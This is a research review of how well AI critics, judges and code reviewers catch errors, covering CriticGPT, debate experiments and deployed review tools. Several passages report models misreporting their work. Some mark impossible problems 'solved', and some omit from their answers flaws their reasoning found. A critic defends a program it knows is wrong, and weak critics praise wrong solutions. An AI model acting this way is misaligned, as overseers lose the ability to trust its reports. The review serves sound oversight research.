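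A larger bonus favours longer critiques, which miss fewer bugs but invent more. Depending on the bonus, CriticGPT criticised between two and five passages on average. McAleese and colleagues don't know which setting is best for training ChatGPT, because finding out would have meant repeating the whole data collection at each one. People who edited CriticGPT's comments did better than the model alone at any setting, catching about as many bugs and keeping fewer invented ones. Even so, OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) acknowledges that trainers sometimes mislabelled an answer after reading about a problem that didn't exist.

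Two further tests used errors that nobody had planted. In the first, CriticGPT checked answers from ChatGPT's training data, mostly not code, that one person had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, reviewers agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Second reviewers who saw no critique lowered the rating that much for only 6% of such answers. The comparison somewhat favors the critic, because the 24% covers only answers in which it reported a problem. But CriticGPT did find real errors in kinds of text it had hardly trained on.

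In the second test, contractors saw two ChatGPT solutions to a hard programming problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the right one. Critiques from an early version of the critic did not help them significantly. The researchers suspect this was because they had drawn many solutions from ChatGPT to obtain each pair but only one critique per solution.

### Knowing that an answer is wrong and saying why

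A model may be able to classify an answer as bad without being able to identify what is wrong with it. Under the accept-unless-refuted rule, that classification does little to prevent the answer from being accepted. McAleese and colleagues credit *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders and colleagues, 2022) with introducing a measure of this difference, the *discriminator-critique gap*. A discriminator is a model that only classifies answers as good or bad. There is a gap if a model detects flaws when used as a discriminator but leaves them out of its critiques.

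Inserted bugs make it easy to compare the flaws a model notices with those it reports, so McAleese and colleagues trained discriminators to tell programs with inserted bugs from unmodified ones. In the 10% of cases where their largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, critics still named the inserted bug about 54% of the time. A discriminator is therefore a poor measure of what a model knows. McAleese and colleagues left the gap between noticing and reporting flaws to future work.

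Later experiments instead test whether a model that handles a flaw correctly in one place, such as its reasoning or a reply to someone else, ignores the same flaw in another.

### The same error in two places

Jin and colleagues compared a model's own errors with other models' errors, which may fall on questions it finds easier. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, removed this difficulty by using the same error twice. In one condition the user's message contains a question and a wrong answer, for example that 1 + 1 is 3, and the model replies. In the other, the user asks only the question, and the experimenter writes the wrong answer into the beginning of the model's own reply. The model then continues from there as if it had made the mistake itself. Tsui compares how often it reaches the right answer in each condition:

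blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is in the model's reply ÷ accuracy when it is in the user's message).

A model's blind spot is the relative loss of accuracy when an error is in its own reply instead of the user's message. A model that recovers from 80% of the errors in the user's message but only 28% of the same errors in its own reply has a blind spot of 65%. The average over 14 open models was 64.5%, which Han incorrectly cites as the share of errors that survive. The errors ranged from slips in trivial questions to faulty steps in long solutions. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4 also had blind spots, of 52.5% and 41.4% respectively.

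Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, and brief extra training on 5,306 examples of corrected errors reduced it by 76.0%. Tsui traces the problem to training data. In five common collections of example replies, the typical reply contained no words that might introduce a correction, such as "Wait" or "However". In two collections written by reasoning models, the typical reply contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Both improvements were measured only on replies that contained an error. A prompt to reconsider can also lead a model to abandon a right answer, so false alarms matter too.

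The experiment doesn't show that models protect their own work. None of the 14 models had made these mistakes, and the two conditions differ both in whose error it appears to be and in whether the model is starting a new reply or is in the middle of one. Tsui accepts that the design can't separate these influences.

The effect is also much smaller for natural errors. Tsui took mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them to the same models as someone else's. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. They may have lacked the knowledge to recognize the rest, in which case presenting the mistakes as someone else's would not help.

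Reasoning models show a similar contrast. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the reasoning of four open models. In one case the error led the reasoning to conclude $20, but the model's final answer was $18, which was correct. Three versions of DeepSeek-R1 gave a correct answer after uncorrected reasoning like this on 55% to 78% of school-level mathematics problems, and openly corrected the error on fewer than 6%. The models had evidently detected the error, but a person reading the reasoning would have found no sign that they had.

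Phan and colleagues considered two simpler explanations. The models might have memorised the answers, or ignored the reasoning and solved the problem themselves. The pattern persisted on newly written problems, and when the researchers hid the question and showed only the spoiled reasoning.

Corrections were much rarer when the errors were natural. In ordinary runs, the four models' reasoning ended in a wrong conclusion on 1.5% to 17.5% of problems, and their final answers corrected at most about one in nine of these. Errors are planted in problems that the model can usually solve, whereas natural errors occur mostly in problems that it can't. A detection rate measured on planted errors can therefore be several times higher than the rate for natural ones.

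### Impossible problems reported as solved

Yang and Wang asked every model to finish with a status, "solved" or "cannot solve", and didn't warn them that a problem might be flawed. Two independent numerical methods had confirmed each answer. One problem describes a beam lying on a bed that can push it up but can't hold it down. A gauge shows the left end lifting by 3.49 mm in the valid version, as the loads imply, but sinking by 2.84 mm in the flawed version.

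OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reported that it could not solve the flawed version because of the contradiction. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 pointed out the same contradiction, disregarded the gauge, solved the rest and reported the problem as solved. The older Claude Sonnet 5 took the reading as confirmation that the end had stayed down, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 based its answer on the false number.

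Three recent Anthropic models, Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, failed to reject 12 flawed problems out of 90. The models stated the flaw in all 12 replies, and in 11 of them they then answered a corrected problem. An engineer who read the whole reply would notice the warning, but a program that reads only the status would record the problem as "solved". In five of the 11 replies, even the short reason supplied with the status didn't mention the correction. A critic can fail in the same way if it describes an error in its comments and then returns a verdict of "correct".

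The finding rests on few cases, and eight of the 12 concern the beam and its gauge, where it is natural to ignore a suspect instrument. AI raters judged whether each reply stated the flaw and whether its answers fitted a corrected problem, and numerical checks supported the second judgement. The pattern also isn't universal. Claude Opus 4.8 failed to reject 23 flawed problems and mentioned the flaw in only eight of those replies. In five of the eight, it still gave numbers for the impossible situation.

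Models that solved more valid problems did not necessarily reject more flawed ones. Opus 4.8 solved 19 of a separate set of 25 valid problems and GPT-5.5 solved 16, but GPT-5.5 rejected 28 of the 30 flawed problems and Opus 4.8 rejected seven.

Rejection rates also varied between runs. Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 flawed problems in its first three runs, but only 12 in a new run about a day later, although it still solved nearly all the valid ones. Yang and Wang can't tell whether the model had changed or normally varies that much. Alongside the new run, they tested a reply format that replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason.

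| Model | Flawed problems rejected, "cannot solve" offered | Flawed problems rejected, "flawed" offered | Valid problems solved, "cannot solve" offered | Valid problems solved, "flawed" offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 12 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 28 | 30 |
| Opus 4.8 | 9 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 24 | 19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 29 | 25 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 11 | 7 |

Much of the difference between models disappeared when the form gave them an obvious place to report a defect. The new form probably also prompted them to look for flaws, since Opus 4.8 had not mentioned any in most of its earlier failures. Three of the four models solved fewer valid problems with the new form, and two raised a couple of false alarms.

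### Faults that appear in the reasoning but not in the answer

In the engineering study, the replies at least mentioned the flaw somewhere. Chen, Wu and Chang (2026), in *RPCBench*, found many cases in which only the model's private reasoning mentioned a flaw. They planted flaws in 4,623 requests for recommendations of films, news, local businesses, sports goods and books. For example, one user wants a book with type larger than 12 points, but the catalogue doesn't record type sizes. The models saw the request, the available items and some of the user's history, but no instruction to look for flaws.

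For seven models, Chen and colleagues could compare the reasoning with the final answer. In 27% of the cases where the reasoning detected the fault, the answer didn't mention it. The share ranged from 20% for GPT-5.5 to 31% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

It rose to 73% for *underspecified* requests, which lack information needed to choose between the items. Some leave out a requirement, and others depend on personal tastes that the user's history doesn't show. For these requests, the problem came up in the reasoning about 41% of the time and in the answer about 11% of the time.

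Some of these omissions may be sensible. In one example, a user asks which of two weight benches is better for heavy lifting and says it must support "my weight and the plates". Chen and colleagues count the request as faulty because it gives no figure in pounds. But the catalogue lists a 600-pound limit for one bench and none for the other, so a shop assistant might well recommend the first without asking. The 73% therefore shows how often models left a doubt unreported, but it is weaker evidence of how often they should have reported it.

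Three language models did the scoring. On a sample of 500 answers, human annotators agreed with them 95% of the time about whether an answer had detected the fault. The sample covered final answers, so it is only indirect evidence that the models scored the reasoning correctly.

### Which flaws go unnoticed

Yang and Wang also gave 13 of the models an ordinary critic's task, which makes it possible to compare kinds of flaw. The models examined 21 worked solutions with one wrong step each, along with the correct originals. They also received 20 pairs of simpler mechanics problems in which the flawed version had missing, contradictory or impossible data, or rested on some other false premise. The totals for all 13 models are as follows:

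| Flaw | Instruction | Flaws caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong step in a solution | Check the solution | 261 of 273 (96%) | 2 of 273 |
| Faulty problem | Solve the problem | 143 of 260 (55%) | 0 of 259 |
| Faulty problem | Solve, but first check for flaws | 239 of 260 (92%) | 12 of 260 |

The models located the wrong step in 259 of the 261 cases where they detected one. GPT-5.5 was less successful at locating the natural errors in Kong and colleagues' proofs. The mechanics problems are easier, and a single changed step is easier to point to than a flawed line of argument. The sample is also small, so a model that finds all 21 errors could still have a true miss rate of more than 10%.

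*False premises* go unnoticed largely because models are not asked to look for them. Opus 4.8 found all 21 wrong steps, but it rejected only six of the 20 faulty problems without a warning and 17 with one. The explanation has good support, since the recommendation experiment gave a similar result in a different field. Without a warning, 11 models detected an average of 51.5% of the planted faults. In a matched sample with the faults removed, they raised false alarms on only 0.55% of requests. A critic that checks only the answer, and not the question, will probably miss many false premises.

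Omissions were the hardest faults to detect in that experiment. In their answers, the models flagged 77% of requests that depended on unavailable information and 63% of those that contained a contradiction, but only 10% of those that left something out. A critic can compare two contradictory passages but has no passage to quote when something is missing. These results come from a single benchmark, and some of its examples are debatable.

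When a model misuses a software tool and gets no error message, the mistake is a *silent error*. *CRITICTOOL* (Huang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on faulty tool calls, most of which GPT-4o had generated. If a model calls a tool that doesn't exist or leaves out a required input, the system usually returns an error that the model can respond to. If it picks the wrong tool but fills in the inputs correctly, the result looks normal. For example, a request for tomorrow's weather might go to a tool that reports today's. Huang and colleagues observed that models often ignored such errors, or changed course without acknowledging them. This is the least well supported of these claims, because the evidence is mainly a description of behaviour and the models date from 2024 or earlier.

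Errors spread across many parts of an answer may be even harder for critics to catch. CriticGPT's developers say they did not study such errors, and the later experiments reveal little about them, because a planted flaw is nearly always a single changed step, number or sentence.

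## Experiments in which a judge rules on the critic's objection

A correct objection has no effect unless the judge upholds it, and a false one does no harm if the judge throws it out. Most of the experiments so far scored critics on their own. When a critic reports to a judge, the pair can fail in three ways:

- The critic finds no flaw in a wrong answer.
- The critic finds a real flaw, but the judge dismisses the objection.
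- The critic objects to a right answer, and the judge upholds the objection.

If the judge rules only on objections, as the accept-unless-refuted rule strictly requires, the error rates of the pair are

miss rate = 1 − (share of wrong answers the critic objects to × share of those objections the judge upholds)

false alarm rate = critic's false alarm rate × share of objections to right answers the judge upholds.

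Suppose the invented critic, with its 30% miss rate and 5% false alarm rate, reports to a judge who upholds 80% of the objections to wrong answers and 20% of the objections to right ones. The false alarm rate falls to 1%, but the miss rate rises to 44%. In the batch of 700 right and 300 wrong answers, 16% of the accepted answers would be wrong, up from 12%. A judge who rules only on objections can overturn mistaken ones but can't catch an error that the critic missed.

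### A weak judge with a stronger critic

Most of the evidence about judges comes from experiments on debate. These usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one model argues for an answer and nobody argues against it. A talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, describes experiments in which judges answered questions about a story they couldn't read, while the debaters could quote from it. In these experiments, debate beat consultancy with both human and AI debaters. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested a wider range of tasks. According to the talk, debate gave no benefit on the tasks where the debaters had no hidden text to quote. On such tasks the judge can already see everything, so a critic can only suggest where to look.

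Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied this harder case. The answerer wrote a program for a competition problem, or solved a puzzle from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver has to infer a rule from a few example grids and apply it to a new one. Hidden tests or the exact target grid showed whether the answer was right. The critic, a copy of the answerer's model, agreed or disagreed with the answer and gave its reasons. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was right. It saw the problem and the answer in every version of the experiment, but the arguments varied:

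- *Answer only*: no arguments.
- *Consultancy*: two speeches by the answerer in defence of its answer.
- *Opening-only debate*: the critic's opening statement.
- *Full debate*: the critic's opening statement, then two rounds of speeches by both sides.

The judge could reject an answer that the critic had endorsed, so these experiments don't follow the accept-unless-refuted rule strictly.

Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages one score for recognising right answers and another for recognising wrong ones. A judge that accepted every answer from Claude Opus 4.6 would be correct 61% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only 0.38. The table shows the gain in macro-F1 from full debate over consultancy, along with the judges' approximate miss rates, calculated from the paper's counts.

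| Answerer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Miss rate, consultancy | Miss rate, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 61% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 49% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 70% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 42% | 42% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 38% | 43% |

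Debate clearly helped the first three judges, mainly by making them accept fewer wrong answers. It did not make any judge reject more right answers. The small changes in the last two rows could be due to chance.

Julian Michael, who worked on earlier debate experiments, objected that macro-F1 could favour debate, because consultancy pushes judges towards agreement and the measure penalises one-sided verdicts. In reply, Elasky and colleagues published plain accuracy figures, which showed gains of 7.6, 10.8 and 10.9 percentage points for the three judges that improved. Michael also doubted that the setup counted as debate, since the critic was free to agree with the answerer. This freedom makes the experiment a weaker test of debate theory but brings it closer to how people use critics in practice.

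The measured benefit also depends on the baseline. Consultancy is a weak baseline because hearing only the answerer's defence made judges more likely to accept wrong answers. When Opus 4.5 saw just the answer, it accepted about 41% of the wrong answers and rejected 35% of the right ones. With the critic's opening statement, it accepted 49% of the wrong answers and rejected about 1% of the right ones. The critic therefore helped this judge mainly by stopping it from rejecting right answers.

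### Why the critic has to be better than the judge

Every model in the experiments was better at judging answers than at producing them. This difference, the *generator-verifier gap*, didn't predict where debate helped, although people often give it as the reason critics should work. For example, gpt-oss-120B solved 68% of the programming problems and, as a critic, gave the correct verdict on 80% of the answers. But the smaller gpt-oss-20B judged 83% of the answers correctly without a critic, so it had nothing to gain from a less accurate one.

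The gap between the critic's macro-F1 and the judge's macro-F1 when the judge saw only the answer predicted the benefit. In the three pairings that improved, the critic scored roughly 12 to 20 points higher than the judge, and in the other two it had no real lead.

A further test supports this explanation. Elasky and colleagues kept the Qwen3.5-122B transcripts but replaced the judge with Qwen3.5-122B itself. The new judge scored 0.81 in consultancy, compared with 0.69 for the smaller judge, while the score in debate stayed at about 0.84. Debate therefore improved the larger judge's score by 3.3 points, compared with 14.0 for the smaller judge.

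The judge's instructions also affected the results. The original instructions told the judge to distrust the answerer's defence and to work through an example itself. With simpler instructions, the smaller Qwen judge did better in consultancy, and the gain from debate fell to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues consider the safer estimate. According to the original version of their online summary, the sceptical instructions had made the judge reject many more right answers without catching many more wrong ones. But gpt-oss-20B did worse with the simpler instructions, partly because it more often returned verdicts in an unreadable format.

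*When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), a rewritten version of the summary, adds three pairings on mathematics. Debate beat consultancy in two of them, bringing the total to five out of eight. One of the two was the gpt-oss pairing, which had not improved on code. However, gpt-oss-20B scored 0.75 in debate, 0.68 in consultancy and 0.75 when it saw only the answer, so debate only avoided the harm done by the answerer's one-sided defence.

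Eight pairings are too few to establish a general rule. The effect of the critic's lead over the judge is also hard to separate from the effects of task and model capability, because the most capable models worked on the puzzles and the weaker ones on code. Critic and judge always came from the same model family, so they may have shared more errors than an unrelated pair would.

### Checking an objection or repeating it

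Elasky and colleagues also examined whether the judges checked the critic's claims or only summarised them. Claude Opus read samples of the judges' verdicts and noted whether the judge had done any work of its own, such as tracing the program or deriving the rule of a puzzle. The three judges that benefited from debate did such work in 88% to 100% of the correct verdicts in consultancy and 91% to 100% in debate.

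The other two judges checked less when a critic was present. For gpt-oss-20B, the rate of checking fell from 82% in consultancy to 31% in full debate and 16% in opening-only debate. For Qwen3-4B, it fell from 67% to 53% and 25%. When gpt-oss-20B reached a wrong verdict in a debate, the reviewing model found no sign of checking. Nobody has compared the reviewing model's labels with human ones. Each rate for the code judges is based on only 51 to 89 transcripts, but a fall from 82% to 16% is too large for sampling error to explain.

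A judge that visibly checks an answer may still be following the critic. In the stronger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall (the share of cases it recognised correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Part of this drop is to be expected, since questions that mislead the critic are probably hard for the judge too. But in the rewritten summary, Elasky and colleagues conclude that the judge was "likely just rubber stamping", even though it was instructed to verify the answer.

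The overall scores also indicate that the judges gained from the critics' knowledge but filtered out few of their mistakes. In the three pairings that improved, the judge's macro-F1 with a critic was within 3 points of the critic's own, so taking the critic's verdict without a judge would have worked about as well.

### Two programs in dispute

Elasky and colleagues use one program to illustrate a success and another to illustrate a failure. The full transcripts in their appendix differ from these descriptions in ways that matter for the accept-unless-refuted rule.

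In the first problem, a program receives two numbers, n and s. It has to build a tree with n points in which the sizes of all the subtrees add up to s, or report that none exists. A point's subtree is the point itself and everything below it. The total is smallest when all the other points hang directly from the root, which gives n + (n − 1) = 2n − 1. The answerer's program wrongly set this minimum at n. For n = 3 and s = 3, it output "Yes" and a tree with a total of 5.

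Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs and one trivial case, and accepted the program. In the debate, it worked through n = 3 and s = 3 step by step, found the error and rejected the program. Elasky and colleagues credit the critic with supplying the correct minimum and a failing case. According to the transcript, though, the critic had endorsed the program and listed n = 2 and s = 2 among the tests that the program passed, although no tree with those values exists.

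While preparing its speech, the critic worked out that the minimum was 2n − 1 and that the program would probably fail. It decided to keep defending the program because its instructions told it to present its position as correct. This reasoning leaked into the text of the speech, and the answerer's reply refers to the case n = 2 and s = 2. The judge may therefore have got the idea for its test from the leak. It ruled that both the program and the critic's endorsement were wrong. Under the strict rule, the faulty program would have been accepted, because the critic had raised no objection for the judge to uphold.

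The second problem was to find how many grid points must be blocked to seal off a disc of radius n. The answerer's program rounded n up to the next power of two and multiplied by four. The critic objected that the program computed 4 × n, and so printed 12 instead of 16 for n = 3, and 0 instead of 1 for n = 0. The judge dismissed the objection and accepted the program with 99% confidence, but hidden tests showed that the program was wrong.

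The judge was right to reject this objection, because the critic had misread the program. The code in the transcript contains a special case for n = 0, and prints 1. Elasky and colleagues instead present the objection as true and say the judge invented the special case.

The real bug was in the formula, which made the program print 16 for n = 4 instead of 20. The critic had accepted the formula in its last speech. The judge accepted it too, and wrongly attributed it to the problem statement. When the judge tested n = 10, it took the expected value from the same formula. All three models therefore shared the error, and the dispute over n = 0 did not expose it.

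A score based on verdicts still counts this critic as correct, because it rejected a wrong program. Under the accept-unless-refuted rule, the program would still have been accepted, because the critic's objection was false.

Judges can also invent objections. In another case, the answerer and the critic agreed, correctly, that a program worked. The judge claimed that the program would write to position −1 of a list, which in Python means the last position, and so corrupt the data. The line just before the supposed bug prevents this. Elasky and colleagues suspect that the instruction to construct a counterexample encouraged judges to invent objections. A judge that may rule only on the critic's objections can't make this mistake, but it also can't reject a faulty program that the critic has endorsed, as happened in the tree problem.

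### Why replying to the critic changed little

Critics wrongly rejected between 3.0% and 10.7% of all the programs, but at most 1.7% of the puzzle answers. A faulty trace of a program can convince a judge that doesn't run the code, whereas a false rule for a puzzle usually conflicts with one of the examples.

In one trace of a correct program, the critic left out a step that lowers a counter and concluded that the program would print −1 instead of 3. The answerer pointed out the missing step, but the critic repeated the same trace.

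In the three pairings that benefited from debate, verdicts with and without the later speeches matched in 94% to 99% of cases, and the scores did not differ measurably, although replies like the answerer's should help a judge reject false objections. The speeches did affect Qwen3-4B, which switched from rejecting to accepting 104 answers and from accepting to rejecting 28, but these changes included about as many mistakes as corrections.

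The critic's opening already gave its verdict and reasons, so a judge that followed the critic needed nothing more. Each side wrote its speech without seeing the other's speech from the same round. Neither could change its position after the opening, so a critic that realised its objection was false could not withdraw it. The result is therefore weak evidence about exchanges in which a critic can concede a point or the judge can ask about a specific step.

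Replies may also be more useful in training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes models trained to debate using rewards from an AI judge. When the judge was deliberately weakened, letting the answerer reply to the critic raised accuracy nearly to the level reached with the normal judge and no reply. Debaters trained together may learn to use replies in ways that untrained debaters don't.

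### When the answerer decides what to do with an objection

Many systems have no separate judge, so the critic's objection goes back to the answerer, which decides whether to change its answer. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, traced the outcome of every objection in such a system. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved 52 of 100 olympiad problems with numerical answers. Three critics each reviewed its solutions: the same Gemini model, OpenAI's mid-sized gpt-oss-20b, and Llama-3.1-8B, which could solve almost none of the problems. If a critic rejected a solution, the answerer saw the criticism and revised the solution once.

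| Critic | Wrong answers rejected (of 48) | Right answers rejected (of 52) | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Right answers at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 52 |
| Same model | 41 | 18 | 9 | 3 | 58 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27 | 1 | 12 | 0 | 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 52 |

The model reviewing its own work caught the most errors but also rejected 35% of its right answers. The gain of 12 right answers with gpt-oss-20b is statistically significant, but the gain of 6 from self-review and the difference between the two gains could both be due to chance.

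The critics differed most clearly in which answers they rejected. When a rejection led the answerer to change its answer, the new answer was right in 9 of 35 cases after self-review and in 12 of 24 after a review by gpt-oss-20b. The paper's title refers to the lack of a significant difference between these rates, but Tanveer acknowledges that the samples were too small to rule one out, so repairs may well depend on the critic too. It is also unclear how much of the contrast between critics comes from their strength, because each belonged to a different model family and one was judging its own work.

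Using Llama-3.1-8B as the critic changed nothing and doubled the number of tokens used. Its reviews mostly restated the solution in polished language and labeled it correct. For one solution, which gave the answer 6 when the correct answer was 133, the review included praise for identifying a circle and finding the area, and listed no errors. A reader who judged the review by its detail would have thought the solution had been checked. Tanveer had shortened the critics' instructions and showed them only the end of long solutions. Under the earlier instructions, Llama had returned mostly empty reviews.

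Self-review produced detailed but false criticism. On a problem about counting circles, the answerer correctly answered 17. The critic objected that some of the 17 circles must coincide, citing the nine-point circle, which passes through nine special points of a triangle. The answerer accepted the objection and changed its answer to 7.

This happened with only 3 of the 18 right answers that self-review rejected. In the other 15 cases, the answerer returned the same answer despite the criticism. Self-review looked fairly harmless only because the answerer ignored most of its false objections. If the answerer had replaced all 18 with wrong answers, the final count would have been 43, compared with 52 without review.

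Answerers don't always stick to their original answers. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a model was told to revise its solutions to school-level arithmetic problems, without any criticism, and spoiled 69 of 265 correct ones. When it revised using feedback from a critic that could see the problem, it fixed 23 solutions and spoiled 29. Only about a fifth of this critic's error reports were accurate. Feedback based on the answer key improved the results and spoiled no correct solutions.

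The ranking of two critics can reverse depending on what the system does after an objection. If Tanveer's system had discarded every rejected answer, self-review would have let through 34 right answers and 7 wrong ones, making 17% of the accepted answers wrong. With gpt-oss-20b as the critic, 51 right and 21 wrong answers would have passed, making 29% wrong. A user who mainly wanted to avoid wrong answers would then have chosen self-review.

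Revision changes the order. After self-review, 42% of the final answers were wrong, compared with 36% after review by gpt-oss-20b. Revision replaced 23 wrong answers with different wrong answers after self-review, and 12 after review by gpt-oss-20b. No critic examined these new answers, because the system accepted each revised answer without a second review.

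## Critics in use: code review and training rewards

In Tanveer's experiment, which critic did better depended on what the system did after an objection. In everyday use, it also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A code reviewer that raises false alarms wastes developers' time. When a critic's verdicts serve as training rewards, no developer has to read them, but rewarding a model for a wrong answer trains it to give more such answers.

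### What a comment is worth

OpenAI's code reviewer examines *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to a shared program. Unlike the earlier CriticGPT, it can search the whole program and run code. It still turns up many possible bugs that it can't confirm, so it needs a threshold for reporting them. Trębacz and colleagues want the findings that maximise

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

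Suppose that catching a bug in review saves 60 minutes of later work, checking a comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10. Reporting a finding that is 80% likely to be right saves an average of 48 − 5 − 2 = 41 minutes. Reporting one that is 10% likely to be right loses an average of 8 minutes (6 − 5 − 9 = −8), so the reviewer should leave it out. The break-even point is about 21%. A reviewer that leaves out ten findings at the 10% level deliberately lets about one real bug through.

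The threshold depends on how long the bug would take to fix later and how long the comment takes to check. If the bug would take ten hours to fix later, a finding is worth reporting even if it is only 3% likely to be right. If a comment takes an hour to check, reporting a bug that would take an hour to fix later saves no time, even if the finding is certain to be right. Checks can take that long. In a talk about the reviewer, Trębacz recalls comments that looked wrong at first but turned out to be right after an hour's work.

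False alarms also drive developers away, which is why OpenAI accepts more missed bugs. If a reviewer finds 90% of bugs but half the developers ignore it, it prevents 45% of them, while one that finds 70% and is read by everyone prevents 70%. Even a correct comment can do more harm than good, for example if it points out a typo in somebody's private notes.

Users can move the threshold by telling the reviewer to report only critical, certain bugs or to report everything it finds. Instructions can also move it by accident. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) compared the verdicts of six AI reviewers under different instructions. The reviewers rejected 10.6% of the correct programs when asked only for a verdict, and 16.0% when also asked to explain the verdict and propose a fix. The extra strictness caught almost no additional faulty programs, because the reviewers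 accepted only about 1% of those either way.

### Bugs that nobody has found yet

In late 2025, OpenAI's reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, the company's coding system. Authors changed the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written code. Trębacz and colleagues take this as a sign that the reviewer works about equally well on both, although they acknowledge the two sets of reviewed changes differ.

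The comparison matters because Codex and the reviewer share an underlying model, which might overlook its own mistakes. But the reviewer doesn't comment on mistakes it overlooks, so neither percentage measures them. The gap between 46% and 53% is also hard to interpret, because the reviewer may raise more false alarms on Codex's code, or people may put less effort into code they didn't write.

To measure how often the reviewer missed bugs, OpenAI tested it on bugs that an earlier reviewer had reported and people had confirmed. The reviewer found a large share of the serious ones while using a small fraction of the tokens spent writing the code. When the researchers reduced its budget, recall fell faster on model-written code than on human-written code.

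A test that scores a new reviewer on bugs an earlier model found can't count unknown bugs. Suppose a program has 100 bugs and the earlier model found 60. If the new reviewer finds 54 of those and 10 of the other 40, its measured recall is 90% but its true recall is 64%. The 10 new findings don't improve its score, because somebody would first have to check whether they are right. The test also favours bugs that such models can find, since an earlier model had to find each one.

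A small trial in mathematics shows the same gap. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, reports using AI to check a few dozen published papers. The AI flagged a mistake in five, and all five mistakes were real. Some flags were counterexamples to published theorems. Another concerned a paper Castillo-Ramirez co-wrote, where one proof misdescribed some of the objects involved, although the theorem still seems to hold.

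Five correct flags out of five are limited evidence that the AI's flags are reliable. If only 55% of such flags were right, five in a row would still all be right about 5% of the time. No one knows how many mistakes the AI missed in the other papers, either. The flags were still worth having because they were quick to check. Castillo-Ramirez notes that a mathematician can confirm a specific counterexample in a few minutes, whereas certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks.

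### What developers do with the comments

Later reports on code review cover more comments but don't count misses either. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a system in which several agents search a pull request for bugs and then verify the findings to remove false alarms. The share of Anthropic's own pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, and engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. The true share of incorrect findings may be higher, since an engineer can ignore a comment without marking it. A review costs $15 to $25 on average, which OpenAI's formula doesn't include.

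*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 54,713 AI comments on open-source Python projects. Project members marked 72.9% of the comments from GitHub's Copilot as resolved, 67.2% of those from the coding tool Cursor and 54.8% of those from Codex. These rates are a poor way to rank the tools' accuracy, because the tools comment on different things. Nearly nine in ten of Codex's resolved comments concerned code that didn't work properly, while Copilot's more often suggested another approach or better documentation. Developers were also much more likely to resolve a comment that came with a ready-made change, so the rates partly measure how easy the comments were to act on.

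A comment can go unresolved for reasons other than being wrong. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions of unresolved comments. In 114 of them, the developer had accepted the comment but never marked it as resolved, and in 112 the developer had written the code that way on purpose. The comment was factually wrong in 63. In 12 more, the AI had overlooked an existing fix, in one case four lines above. Developers had replied to only 1,056 of the 15,652 unresolved comments, so their reasons for ignoring the rest are unknown.

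A resolved review comment doesn't prove that anyone fixed the bug. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) points out that a developer can apply a suggested edit or close a discussion without fixing it.

### Treating a clean review as approval

Developers see every false alarm a reviewer raises but few of the bugs it misses. A reviewer that rarely raises false alarms can therefore earn more trust than its miss rate justifies. In the talk, Trębacz says that OpenAI has begun to see people treat a clean review as proof that code is safe to release, although few problems seem to have slipped through so far.

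Some products now let the critic act as a judge as well. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that Copilot's approval can count towards the number a change needs before merging. GitHub leaves this setting off by default, and Anthropic's reviewer can't approve changes.

*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 47% of whom said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code the same agents wrote. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey.

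People also seem to be examining code less closely. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracked human review comments in open-source AI research projects. By June 2026, comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for changes made with AI, and to 46% for other changes. Over-trust, longer changes or better code could each explain the fall.

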